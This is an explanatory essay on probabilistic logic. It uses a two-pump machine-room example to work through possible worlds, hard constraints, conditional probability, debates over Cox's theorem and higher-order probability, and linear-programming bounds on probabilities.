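# Combining logic and probability: hard constraints, uncertain knowledge and properties across possible worlds

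## Possible worlds and the probability of a sentence

Logic and probability theory are two of the main formal tools for studying reasoning. Logic determines what must be true if certain other things are true, and probability theory measures how likely things are when nobody knows for certain. Attempts to combine the two go back to Leibniz and continue through Boole, Keynes and Carnap. Researchers in artificial intelligence later took up the project for a practical reason, which Stuart Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) gives as "the world is uncertain and it has things in it."

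"Things" here means objects together with their properties and relations: pumps and the rooms they stand in, people and their children. First-order logic describes these well, but it cannot express that a leak is unlikely. Probability theory can, but many of its standard tools need a fixed list of variables. The best-known example is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities of each variable depend on a few others. It can describe two hundred pumps if someone draws a node for each, but it cannot express a single rule about every pump.

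A small example shows how logic and probability fit together. A machine room has two pumps, a and b, and one alarm. Whether a pump leaks on a given day is a matter of chance, but the wiring guarantees that if any pump leaks, the alarm sounds.

### Sentences, worlds and entailment

Propositional logic, the simplest logic, treats whole statements as units, called atoms, that are either true or false. The machine room has three atoms: "a leaks", "b leaks" and "the alarm sounds". Longer sentences combine atoms with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". "If … then" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. "If a leaks, the alarm sounds" is false only when a leaks and the alarm stays silent. If a is dry, the sentence is true whether or not the alarm sounds.

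In propositional logic the wiring rule needs one clause per pump. First-order logic adds names for objects, predicates such as Leaks(x), and two phrases that range over objects: "for all", written ∀, and "there exists", written ∃. A first-order sentence is a statement built from these, and one such sentence covers every pump:

∀x (Leaks(x) ⇒ Alarm)

Here x ranges over the pumps. The sentence is equivalent to (∃x Leaks(x)) ⇒ Alarm, "if any pump leaks, the alarm sounds". Replacing x with a and then b gives the rule's two groundings, Leaks(a) ⇒ Alarm and Leaks(b) ⇒ Alarm. First-order logic shortens the rules only a little with two pumps, but enormously in richer settings. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about 100,000 pages in propositional logic and a tiny fraction of that in first-order logic.

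A possible world is a description of how things could be that is complete enough to make every sentence of the language true or false. In propositional logic, a world assigns true or false to each atom, so three atoms give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. In first-order logic, a world consists of a domain (the set of objects that exist in it), an assignment of names to those objects, and a record of which predicates and relations hold of which objects. "For all x" then means all x in that world's domain.

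A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion holds in every world where the premises hold. The wiring rule and "a leaks" together entail "the alarm sounds", but the wiring rule and "the alarm sounds" do not entail that anything leaks, because the rule also holds in a world where the alarm sounds and both pumps are dry. Contradictory premises hold in no world, so they entail every sentence, and a single inconsistency therefore makes a purely logical knowledge base useless.

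### Adding up worlds

A probability model assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible world, and the numbers sum to 1. The step that joins it to logic is short. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which the sentence is true:

P(S) = Σ P(w), summed over all worlds w in which S is true.

Logic determines the worlds in which a sentence is true, and adding the probabilities of those worlds gives the sentence's marginal probability. This works for any sentence in the language, including long quantified ones that nobody had in mind when choosing the probabilities.

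Carnap proposed defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, but his language had only names and one-place predicates, with no quantifiers. Haim Gaifman extended this approach to full first-order languages in the 1960s. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) explains that the extension does not compete with ordinary probability theory, because a statistician's "event" is already a set of possible worlds and a sentence picks out such a set. *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) brought the possible-worlds definition to artificial intelligence, where it is still in use. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) applies it to ProbLog, a language for logic programs with probabilities, where the probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which the query is true.

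Ordinary logic is the extreme case in which a single world has probability 1. Every sentence then has probability 1 if it is true in that world and 0 if it is false. Valid arguments also preserve certainty, so if all the premises have probability 1, the conclusion does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this theorem as the first and easiest link between logic and probability.

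The truth of "a leaks and b leaks" depends only on the truth of its two parts, but its probability depends on more than their probabilities. If a leaks with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.2, the probability that both leak could be anything from 0 (they never leak on the same day) to 0.2 (b leaks only when a does). The probabilities of the possible worlds determine which value is correct. Probabilities therefore can't be treated as degrees of truth, with 0.3 meaning "slightly true".

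If a world also records the exact rate of a leak as a real number, there are more worlds than even an infinite list could hold, and each one will usually have probability zero. The probability of a sentence is then an integral over worlds instead of a sum, as in *Foundations of MT-PDCL* (2026), which defines a rule-based logic over an infinite space of worlds. Not every set of worlds can have a probability in this setting, so the definitions must guarantee that the set of worlds where a sentence is true does have one.

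### The pumps, with a hard constraint

A hard constraint is a sentence that must be true in every world with nonzero probability. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) describes a first-order knowledge base as a set of hard constraints, so a world that violates even one formula has probability zero. In the machine room, three of the eight worlds break the wiring rule, namely those in which a, b or both leak and the alarm is silent. These worlds are logically possible, and a cut wire could produce one, but they get probability zero because the modeller has decided to trust the wiring.

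Five worlds remain, and the last column of the table gives one of the many probability models that respect the rule. In this model, pump a leaks with probability 0.3 and pump b with probability 0.2, the two leaks are independent, and there is a small chance of a false alarm.

| World | Pump a | Pump b | Alarm | Probability in one example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | dry | silent | 0.55 |
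| 2 | dry | dry | sounds | 0.01 |
| 3 | leaks | dry | sounds | 0.24 |
| 4 | dry | leaks | sounds | 0.14 |
| 5 | leaks | leaks | sounds | 0.06 |

Pump a leaks in worlds 3 and 5, so the probability that it leaks is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The alarm sounds in worlds 2 to 5, so the probability that it sounds is 0.45.

The rule does not determine the probabilities in the table's last column, which can be any five non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For example, giving world 1 probability 1 makes the alarm certain to be silent, while giving world 2 probability 1 makes it certain to sound with both pumps dry. The rule does require some sentences to be at least as probable as others. The alarm sounds in every one of the five worlds where a leaks, so the sum for the alarm includes every term in the sum for the leak and perhaps some more. The alarm is therefore at least as probable as the leak in a, and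 by the same reasoning at least as probable as the leak in b. It is also at least as probable as "a or b leaks", which is a slightly stronger result. Gaifman and Snir list the general principle, that a sentence cannot be more probable than one it entails, among the elementary consequences of their axioms.

### Conditional probability, and what a zero does

Conditional probability is how a model takes in news. The probability of S given E is

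P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is greater than 0.

Conditioning on E means removing every world where E is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. If the alarm sounds, world 1 is removed, the other four have total probability 0.45, and the probability that a leaks rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.45, or two thirds. If the alarm is silent, only world 1 remains, so both pumps are certainly dry. This second result follows from the hard constraint, regardless of the particular numbers in the table.

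The probability of an if-then sentence is easy to confuse with a conditional probability, but the two can differ greatly. In Russell's model of a house, a burglary has probability 0.003 and an earthquake, independently, 0.002. The sentence "if there is a burglary, there is an earthquake" has probability 0.997006, but only because it is true in every world without a burglary, and those worlds have nearly all the probability. The probability of an earthquake given a burglary is still 0.002. An expert who estimates that "if this, then that" holds 90 per cent of the time could mean either probability, so the modeller needs to ask which before using the number. The problem mostly disappears for hard constraints, because if the if-then sentence has probability 1, the conditional probability is also 1 whenever it is defined.

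Adding a rule to an existing model also takes care, because it can change the model's other probabilities. Suppose that, across all eight worlds, a leaks with probability 0.3, b leaks with probability 0.2 and the alarm sounds with probability 0.5, all independently. Conditioning on the wiring rule leaves five worlds with a total probability of 0.78. After rescaling, the probability that a leaks is 0.15 / 0.78, or about 0.19. The rule concerns the alarm, but adding it this way makes pump a look more reliable. Only worlds with a leak can break the rule, so conditioning removes a larger share of the probability from worlds where a leaks than from worlds where it doesn't. A modeller who wants a to leak with probability 0.3 *after* the rule is in place has to build that into the model, as the table above does.

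The zeros are permanent for anyone who learns only by conditioning, because rescaling a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Gaifman and Snir call it a kind of dogmatism to give probability zero to a logically consistent sentence, since no evidence can then change the verdict. If an engineer finds pump a leaking under a silent alarm, the model of the machine room cannot be updated, because conditioning would require dividing by zero. This behaviour is right for truths of arithmetic and definitions of words, but it is a poor fit for wiring and a worse one for most of what people know. Richardson and Domingos note that interesting rules that are always true are very hard to find in most domains, and their remedy is to make worlds that break a rule less probable rather than impossible.

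### Which objects exist

The five-world table assumes that there are exactly two pumps and that a and b are different pumps. First-order logic on its own assumes neither. Its worlds may contain unnamed objects, and two names may refer to the same object. It is therefore an open-universe language, in which it can be uncertain which objects exist. A closed-universe language adds the assumptions of *unique names*, meaning that different names refer to different objects, and *domain closure*, meaning that only named objects exist.

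In Russell's example, the only facts are that Bill is the father of William and that Bill is the father of Junior, and the question is how many children Bill has. A database query returns exactly 2. In first-order logic, the facts are compatible with any number from 1 up, because "William" and "Junior" may be two names for the same boy and Bill may have other children. Databases usually also make the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the table as false. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) gives an example in which a table of co-authors pairs Einstein with Erdős and Erdős with von Neumann. Since no row pairs Einstein with von Neumann, the database treats "Einstein and von Neumann were co-authors" as false, although the fact may just not have been entered.

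The difference changes probabilities as well as counts. In a closed universe of two pumps, "some pump leaks" and "a leaks or b leaks" are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability. If there may be a third pump behind a panel, "some pump leaks" may be true while a and b are both dry, so it can be more probable than "a leaks or b leaks". A real leak may then have triggered the alarm that looked false in world 2.

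A closed universe is simpler to work with. Two names and one two-place relation give four possible facts, and so 2⁴ = 16 worlds, whereas an open universe allows infinitely many. Richardson and Domingos adopt both assumptions, in part to keep the number of worlds finite, though they also show how to relax them. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) observes that formalisms combining logic and probability typically fix a finite set of names in advance, and argues that full first-order logic, with its domain left open, is a promising basis for the next generation of them. A closed universe suits a machine room with a complete parts list, but not a radar operator, who sees blips and has to work out how many aircraft are behind them. Some models handle such cases by treating the objects themselves as uncertain.

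Anyone building a model that combines logic and probability first has to decide what each probability is about. If the stated probabilities fit many distributions, the modeler can report bounds or settle on one distribution by weighting rules, attaching probabilities to individual facts, or writing a program that generates whole worlds, including the objects in them. The modeler then has to choose whether to compute answers exactly or by sampling, and whether a neural network should supply some of the inputs. Finally, the modeler has to judge how far to trust a result about a general law, an unproved theorem or a safety guarantee, and when a high probability is enough reason to believe something outright.

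## Saying what each probability is about

Suppose the engineers give the modeller of the machine room three notes: "one pump in five leaks", "pump b leaks with probability 0.2" and "if pump a leaks, the alarm sounds nine times out of ten". The first describes a population of pumps, the second gives a degree of belief about a single pump, and the third gives the probability of one event given another. Attaching a number to the wrong thing in a formula usually causes no obvious error, because the probabilities of the worlds still sum to 1.

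### Chances over objects and chances over worlds

Joseph Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (1990) uses birds to distinguish two meanings of "probability". Saying that a randomly chosen bird flies with probability above 0.9 gives statistical information about birds. The same claim about a particular bird, Tweety, expresses a degree of belief, since Tweety either flies or doesn't.

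On the statistical reading, a model is a single world with a domain D and a weight p(d) for each object d, where the weights sum to 1. The probability that a randomly chosen x satisfies a formula φ is

Pₓ(φ(x)) = Σ p(d), summed over all objects d in D of which φ is true.

The subscript marks x as the thing chosen at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a vase of five black and four white marbles, each with weight 1/9, so a random marble is black with probability 5/9. For two draws with replacement the weights multiply, so black followed by white has probability 5/9 × 4/9 = 20/81. "More than three quarters of birds fly" needs a conditional probability, because the domain also contains things that aren't birds. This is the weight of the flying birds divided by the weight of all the birds.

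On the belief reading, each world has a weight, and P(φ) is the sum of the weights of the worlds in which φ is true. The encyclopedia's example has four white marbles, four black marbles and a ninth of unknown colour. There are two worlds, each with probability 1/2, so the ninth marble is black with probability 1/2. But the proportion of black marbles is 5/9 in one world and 4/9 in the other.

Halpern shows that the two readings combine easily. A statement about proportions is true or false in each world, so a distribution over worlds gives it a probability like any other sentence. In the five-world model of the machine room, counting each pump equally, the proportion of leaking pumps is 0 in worlds 1 and 2, one half in worlds 3 and 4, and 1 in world 5. The probability that at least half the pumps leak is therefore 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.44. The expected proportion is 0.25, which differs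 from the probability that each individual pump leaks, 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b.

Going from the statistic "a quarter of pumps leak" to the belief "this pump leaks with probability 0.25" requires assuming that, as far as the modeller knows, this pump is a random pick from the population. That assumption is reasonable for a new pump, but not for one with a puddle under it.

### Each pump, every pump

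Even when every probability is about worlds, the order of the words matters. Frisch and Haddawy's *Probability as a Modal Operator* (1988) borrows an example from a cartoon in which a general offers the President two missile defence systems. Plan A stops each missile with an 80 per cent chance. Plan B has an 80 per cent chance of stopping all the missiles. In formulas, with x ranging over missiles:

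Plan A: ∀x (P(Stopped(x)) = 0.8)

Plan B: P(∀x Stopped(x)) = 0.8

Plan B stops every missile in worlds with total probability 0.8. It may also stop some missiles in the remaining worlds, so it stops each missile with probability at least 0.8. Plan B is therefore at least as good as Plan A for any given missile, and it can be much better at stopping all of them. If Plan A stops each of ten missiles independently with probability 0.8, it stops all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

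"There exists" causes the same kind of confusion. In the machine room, P(∃x Leaks(x)) is 0.44, but no individual pump has a 0.44 probability of leaking. "Probably some employee is a thief" may be true of a large firm even if no particular employee is likely to be one.

Putting "for all x" outside the probability also requires an assumption about which objects exist. Frisch and Haddawy assume that every world contains the same missiles. Without that assumption, the modeller has to decide what Plan A guarantees about a missile that exists in only some worlds.

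### Why a statistic is not a sentence with a probability

Nilsson's approach assigns probabilities only to sentences. Fahiem Bacchus's *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (1988) argues that this approach can represent degrees of belief but has no convenient way to state claims such as "more than 90 per cent of birds fly". Bacchus grants that first-order logic can in principle build up enough set theory to count birds, but he goes through the simpler options and argues that none of them works.

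Propositional logic has no variables, so it can't express a relation between being a bird and flying that concerns no bird in particular. Next comes the universal sentence with a probability attached, P(∀x (Bird(x) ⇒ Fly(x))) > 0.9. But a single flightless bird makes the universal sentence false, so anyone who is more than 10 per cent confident that some bird can't fly must reject the formula, however many other birds fly. The most tempting candidate moves the quantifier outside:

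∀x (P(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.9)

This formula requires the conditional probability to be high for every individual, so one known exception makes it false. If everyone knows that a bird c is flightless, then P(Fly(c) | Bird(c)) is low. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman had suggested conditioning on more knowledge, for instance that c is an ostrich. Bacchus replies that this gives a different conditional probability, while the one in the formula stays low.

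A defender of the formula could take P to be a belief held before learning anything about any individual, so that c is not yet an exception. A weaker form of Bacchus's point would still hold, because the formula does not determine what proportion of birds fly. Suppose that with probability 0.95 every bird flies, and otherwise none does. Each bird would then satisfy the formula, but there would be a 5 per cent chance that no bird flies.

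Bacchus also shows that writing both "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" as formulas of this kind, alongside the hard rule that penguins are birds, limits how confident anyone can be that a particular thing is a penguin. Suppose both thresholds are 0.9, and let t be any name. At most a tenth of the probability that t is a bird can belong to worlds where t doesn't fly, while at least nine tenths of the probability that t is a penguin must belong to such worlds. Since penguins are birds, 0.9 × P(Penguin(t)) ≤ 0.1 × P(Bird(t)), so nobody can be more than about 11 per cent confident that t is a penguin, even while looking at t. Bacchus's own bound is looser, about 0.5. He also concludes that nobody could be confident that penguins exist, but this doesn't follow. "Some penguin exists" can be far more probable than any of its instances, just as "some pump leaks" has probability 0.44 when neither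 pump exceeds 0.3.

His remedy is a logic with genuine random variables, in which the x in "a random x" differs from the x in "for all x". Halpern's weights on objects serve the same purpose.

### "If" is not "given"

The third note from the engineers contains an "if", and this is where modellers most often slip. The probability of the sentence A ⇒ C and the conditional probability of C given A are related by

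P(A ⇒ C) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(C | A)),

because the sentence is false only in worlds where A is true and C is not. For the burglary and earthquake in Russell's house, this gives 1 − 0.003 × 0.998 = 0.997006, against a conditional probability of 0.002. "If there is a burglary, the moon is cheese" would still score 0.997.

The mistake can also cause errors in the other direction. Suppose the wiring is unreliable and the alarm responds to nine out of ten leaks in pump a. A modeller who writes P(Leaks(a) ⇒ Alarm) = 0.9 assigns probability 0.1 to pump a leaking while the alarm stays silent. Pump a leaks with probability 0.3, so the alarm in the model misses one leak in three. The correct statement is P(Alarm | Leaks(a)) = 0.9, which gives Leaks(a) ⇒ Alarm a probability of 0.97.

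Some conditional probabilities in the five-world table are not the probability of any sentence, so replacing A ⇒ C with a cleverer sentence would not help. Every world there has a probability in whole hundredths, so every sentence does too, but the probability that b leaks given that the alarm sounds is 0.20 / 0.45, or 4/9. A richer set of worlds might contain a sentence with probability 4/9, but the philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that no such sentence can keep matching the conditional probability as evidence comes in. Suppose a sentence A → C always had the probability of C given A, even after conditioning on new evidence. Its probability would be 1 after learning C and 0 after learning not-C. The average of these two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is P(C), so the sentence's probability beforehand would be P(C) and C would be independent of A. For the alarm and pump b, that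 would make 4/9 equal to 0.2. This is why probabilistic languages give conditional probability its own notation.

### Does probability theory already extend logic?

Some people hold that probability theory is itself a kind of logic, which would make all this care over translation look excessive. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases. His later textbook, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, goes further and describes the rules of probability as "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind.

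Jaynes relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox started from a number Bel(V | U), the credibility of V given U, and required it to obey two qualitative rules. The credibility of not-V must be a function of the credibility of V alone. The credibility of "V and V′" must be a function F of the credibility of V and that of V′ given V. With smoothness conditions on these functions, Cox concluded that any such system is ordinary probability on a different scale.

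The proof needs F to be associative, meaning that F(x, F(y, z)) equals F(F(x, y), z) for all numbers x, y and z. The two rules guarantee this only for triples of numbers that occur as credibilities, and a finite set of possibilities has only finitely many such triples. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) uses this fact to build a counterexample on a domain of 12 points. It starts from a probability distribution whose weights make certain ratios coincide, then shifts two of the weights by a tiny amount δ for some of the conditional credibilities. The result still obeys Cox's rules, with an F that is infinitely differentiable. But F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19 and F(3/11, 11/19) is 3/19. Associativity would make them equal, so no rescaling turns these credibilities into probabilities.

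The mathematician Jeff Paris had already repaired the proof by adding an assumption that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there are nested sets whose conditional credibilities come arbitrarily close to those numbers. This forces the domain to be infinite. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) points out that the repaired theorem therefore does not cover a roll of two dice, which is a problem for Jaynes, who insisted on starting from finite sets. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern corrected his account of the history, acknowledging that Cox had noticed in 1946 that he needed associativity. Halpern still thought it was a strong assumption. Others have proposed different repairs, including a version by Knuth and Skilling for finite domains.

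A cleaner route came from Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, who makes no assumption about how credibilities combine or even that they are numbers. He writes A | X for the plausibility of A given a premise X, and asks for four things that propositional logic already has:

1. Logically equivalent premises and conclusions get the same plausibility.
2. Defining a new symbol changes nothing for sentences that don't mention it.
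3. Adding an unrelated, consistent premise changes nothing.
4. If, given X, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Much of the weight falls on the fourth requirement. A system with only the values "true", "false" and "unknown" meets the other three, but it breaks the fourth, which forces infinitely many values because chains of implication can be as long as one likes. From all four together Van Horn derives a unique answer:

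P(A | X) = (number of truth assignments satisfying A and X) / (number satisfying X).

Given only the wiring rule, five assignments remain and pump a leaks in two of them, so a leaks with probability 2/5. Anyone who thinks the probability should be 0.3 has to put a reason for it in the premise. One way is to add ten auxiliary atoms, exactly one of which is true, and let a leak in three of the ten cases. Five more such atoms, with b leaking in one of the five cases, give b its probability of 0.2. If the premise then *defines* the alarm as sounding exactly when some pump leaks, a's probability stays at 0.3, as the second requirement guarantees. The one-way wiring rule instead lets the alarm be on or off when both pumps are dry, so those cases count double and a leaks in only 15 of 78 cases. This gives about 0.19, the same probability that came from conditioning on the rule in the previous section.

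So, by the theorem, the premise determines the probabilities of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". Van Horn leaves open whether all background knowledge fits into such a formula. Quantifiers over a finite list of named objects do fit, because if the pumps are a and b, "every pump works" means "a works and b works". Quantifiers over an infinite or unknown domain can't be expanded this way, so "inference of any kind" is broader than what Cox or Van Horn proved.

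### Snarks and boojums

David Chapman's *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness, makes this objection forcefully. Chapman accepts that probability extends propositional logic and says people knew this long before Cox. But he says "logic" usually means predicate calculus, his name for first-order logic, which is good at describing relations among several objects. Probability theory treats "person x is in cave y" as an opaque label for an event. The usual shorthand P(boojum | snark) = 0.4, about the monsters in Lewis Carroll's poem, works only because readers assume that both words refer to the same creature. When the example includes caves and the creatures that live in them, readers have to keep track of who is where without help from the notation.

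Quantifiers fix that, and the generalisation becomes ∀x: P(boojum(x) | snark(x)) = 0.4. Chapman's strongest argument starts here. This formula, G for short, is now a statement of predicate calculus, either true or false, and nobody may know which. A theory of evidence should let its probability change when someone meets a snark called Edward who turns out to be a boojum:

P(G | snark(Edward) ∧ boojum(Edward)) = 0.8

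G contains its own P, so this statement puts a probability inside a quantifier inside another probability. It is unclear what that means, what happens to snarks in the remaining 0.2, or whether the inner statement is false if the true figure is 0.400001. Chapman writes that, in general, "no one yet has an answer to this."

Van Horn's *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017), a reply to Chapman, agrees with his main claim that probability theory does not extend predicate calculus, which Van Horn had thought too obvious to mention. In his view, we use predicate calculus to build models and reason about them, and then apply probability to the models. A commenter on his website, Bayesium, objected that Jaynes and Cox simply assume credibility is a single number, while rival theories use a pair. Van Horn answered that his own theorem derives the single number instead of assuming it.

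On the worlds reading, each world is like a table with a row for every monster and a column for each property, with a probability distribution over the tables. The inner part of the nested formula is true if, for every monster x, the tables in which x is both a snark and a boojum have 40 per cent of the probability of all the tables in which x is a snark.

If the outer P is the same distribution as the inner P, though, the nesting adds nothing. The inner formula describes the distribution, not any particular table, so it is true at every world or at none, and its probability must be 1 or 0. Speranski and Grefenshtein's *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (2026) notes the same redundancy in Halpern's logic of worlds, where a single distribution applies at every world. Chapman's 0.8 is impossible on this reading, so his puzzle is a fair one for anyone who believes in a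 single all-purpose P.

The problem goes away with two distributions. Let the inner probability be the rate at which snarks turn out to be boojums, and let the outer one be a belief about that rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.4 or 0.1, that both seem equally likely at first, and that Edward is equally likely to be a snark in either case. If he is a snark, he is four times as likely to be a boojum at a rate of 0.4 as at 0.1. Learning that he is both therefore raises the belief in 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.8, and Chapman's formula is true as he wrote it. The rate is 0.1 with the remaining probability of 0.2, so the next snark is a boojum with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The rate 0.400001 is not one of the candidates. If the rate could be any number from 0 to 1, each exact value would have probability zero, and it would make sense to ask about a range instead. Starting from a uniform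 belief, the range from 0.39 to 0.41 has probability 0.02 before learning about Edward and 0.016 afterwards.

Logicians had worked out the general version of this decades before Chapman's essay. Haim Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986) supplied the basis, and Ronald Fagin and Halpern developed a related approach in 1988. The key is to give each world its own probability distribution over worlds. "P(φ) is at least q" is true at a world w if w's distribution gives a total probability of at least q to the worlds where φ is true. The inner statement can then be true at some worlds and false at others, so it can itself have a probability. Halpern's *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (1991) allows nesting to any depth, including "the probability that φ has probability at least 1/2 is less than 1/3".

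Frisch and Haddawy extend the idea to quantifiers inside the probability, which is the mixture Chapman was asking about. Their example is a bag with two double-headed coins, three fair ones and five double-tailed ones. The first-order probability of heads depends on which coin is drawn, and the second-order probability is its average, 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Given that the coin is fair, the second-order probability of heads is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. This agrees with what philosophers call Miller's principle, which requires that, given that the lower-level probability of something is r, its higher-level probability is also r.

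Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987) argues that the second level is unnecessary, because one joint distribution over coins and outcomes gives the same answers. This is true for the bag and the snarks. Frisch and Haddawy object that the argument assumes Miller's principle, which they say is not always reasonable. People may be wrong about what they themselves believe, and then the probabilities at the two levels can differ.

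### Proof, and the choice of numbers

Chapman is mistaken if he means that there is no agreed way to give nested probabilities and quantifiers a meaning. Halpern analysed languages that allow a probability inside a quantifier inside a probability, and in which the model determines whether each formula is true. Chapman's claim that there is no general theory of how to reason with such formulas is much better supported.

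For propositional languages, Fagin, Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo gave a sound and complete set of axioms in 1990, so every provable formula is valid (true in all models) and every valid formula has a proof. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (2014) does the same for nested probabilities in models where each agent is certain of its own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes a caveat about infinite sets of premises. No model satisfies "p has positive probability" together with all the premises of the form "p has probability at most a" for positive a. But any finite number of these premises are consistent, so no finite proof can derive the contradiction.

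With quantifiers, no complete axiom system is possible in general, as Halpern's paper shows. In ordinary first-order logic, a program that lists all proofs will eventually reach every valid sentence, but no program can do this for the probabilistic versions. Martín Abadi and Halpern had earlier shown that deciding validity in these logics is as hard as deciding the truth of statements about arithmetic that begin "for every collection of sets of numbers". On the worlds reading, a single one-place predicate such as Leaks(x) is enough to make it this hard, while the reading over objects needs a two-place one.

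Speranski and Grefenshtein show that the problem is just as hard without the sums and products of probabilities that the languages allow. This holds even when formulas may only equate two probabilities or compare one with a variable for a real number, and the sentences inside the probabilities contain no quantifiers. Removing the variables for real numbers lowers the difficulty to that of statements beginning "for every set of numbers", but even then no system with finite proofs can be complete.

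Modellers can work around this by restricting the language. For example, a machine room with a complete parts list has finitely many objects, so every quantifier expands into a finite "and" or "or" and the propositional results apply. Halpern also gives complete axioms for the restricted cases where they exist.

None of these results supplies the probabilities themselves. Rudolf Carnap hoped that the meanings of the words in a language would determine the right ones, but he ended up proposing a family of them, with a parameter that somebody has to choose. He rejected giving every truth assignment equal weight because it prevents learning from experience. However many pumps had leaked, the next one would still leak with probability 1/2. Van Horn keeps the equal weights and, following Jaynes, argues that whatever makes past pumps relevant to future ones belongs in the premise. This restores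 learning, but someone still has to make Carnap's choice, now by putting ten auxiliary cases and three leaks in the premise. Edward's effect on the snark rate likewise depended on a decision to consider only 0.4 and 0.1. Whether a run of instances can ever make a general law probable also depends on a choice of this kind.

The engineers' 0.3 and 0.2 are also either choices or measurements. Even with those two numbers and the wiring rule fixed, the probability that the alarm sounds can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

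## When the stated numbers leave many distributions open: bounds and maximum entropy

The range for the alarm is so wide because a probability model of the machine room has five unknown probabilities, one for each possible world, and the engineers have supplied only two numbers. A modeller can report the whole range, or pick one of the many models that fit those numbers and accept the assumptions that choice adds to the evidence.

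### The machine room as a linear program

In 1854 George Boole asked what the probabilities of some events imply about the probability of another. Theodore Hailperin showed in the 1960s that this question can be answered by linear programming, which means maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum under linear equations and inequalities. Nilsson brought the calculation to artificial intelligence under the name "probabilistic entailment". Each stated probability is a constraint on the distribution over worlds, and the answer to a query is the interval of probabilities it has across all distributions that satisfy these constraints.

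Let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities of the five worlds that obey the wiring rule: all quiet (p₁), a false alarm with both pumps dry (p₂), a leak in a alone (p₃), a leak in b alone (p₄) and leaks in both (p₅). The constraints are:

- p₃ + p₅ = 0.3 (pump a leaks)
- p₄ + p₅ = 0.2 (pump b leaks)
- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ = 1
- none of the five is negative.

The program has no unknowns for worlds that break the wiring rule, so the rule needs no separate equation. A conditional probability can also be written as a linear equation in the unknowns. For example, "The alarm sounds in 90 per cent of a's leaks" becomes P(Alarm and Leaks(a)) − 0.9 × P(Leaks(a)) = 0.

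The marginals give p₃ = 0.3 − p₅ and p₄ = 0.2 − p₅, and the two dry worlds share the remaining 0.5 + p₅ in any proportion. Since p₄ can't be negative, the probability p₅ that both pumps leak lies between 0 and 0.2. The probability that at least one leaks is 0.5 − p₅, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The alarm's probability is 1 − p₁. It falls to 0.3 if b leaks only when a does and there are no false alarms, and it reaches 1 if the alarm also sounds whenever both pumps are dry. Assuming that the leaks are independent sets p₅ to 0.06 and raises the alarm's minimum to 0.44, but the maximum stays at 1 because nothing in the engineers' notes concerns false alarms.

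Conditional probabilities have ranges too. A leak in a always triggers the alarm, so P(Leaks(a) | Alarm) = 0.3 / P(Alarm), which can be anything from 0.3 to 1. At 0.3, the alarm sounds every day, so hearing it is no evidence of a leak.

For small problems the bounds have a formula. Nilsson derives the probabilistic version of the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q:

P(P ⇒ Q) + P(P) − 1 ≤ P(Q) ≤ P(P ⇒ Q).

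*Lp* (2013), on a logic for statistical information, gives an example where P has probability 0.6 and P ⇒ Q has probability 0.8, so the probability of Q is between 0.4 and 0.8. Q can't be more probable than P ⇒ Q because P ⇒ Q is true in every world where Q is true. For the quantified sentences "something is P" and "every P is Q", Nilsson gets the same lower bound for "something is Q" but an upper bound of 1, because some object can be Q even if another is P but not Q.

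Occasionally the interval shrinks to a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the identity P(q) = P(p or q) + P(p ⇒ q) − 1. In the example model from the first section, "a or b leaks" has probability 0.44 and "if a leaks, b leaks" has 0.76, so b's probability must be 0.20. More often the interval has some width, which reflects how much is unknown. Nilsson contrasts a treatment known to work in half of all cases with one that nobody has studied. A single probability of 0.5 might describe either, but the first treatment's interval is the point 0.5 and the second's runs from 0 to 1.

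### Numbers that no distribution fits

The same program detects incoherence. If an engineer assigns probability 0.3 to a leak in a and 0.25 to the alarm, the equations have no solution, because the alarm sounds in every world where a leaks.

In Nilsson's geometric picture, each world is a point with one coordinate per sentence, 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. For the pair "a leaks" and "the alarm sounds", the five worlds land on only three points: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The pair of probabilities given by any distribution over worlds is a weighted average of these points, so the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them, and the engineer's (0.3, 0.25) lies just outside it.

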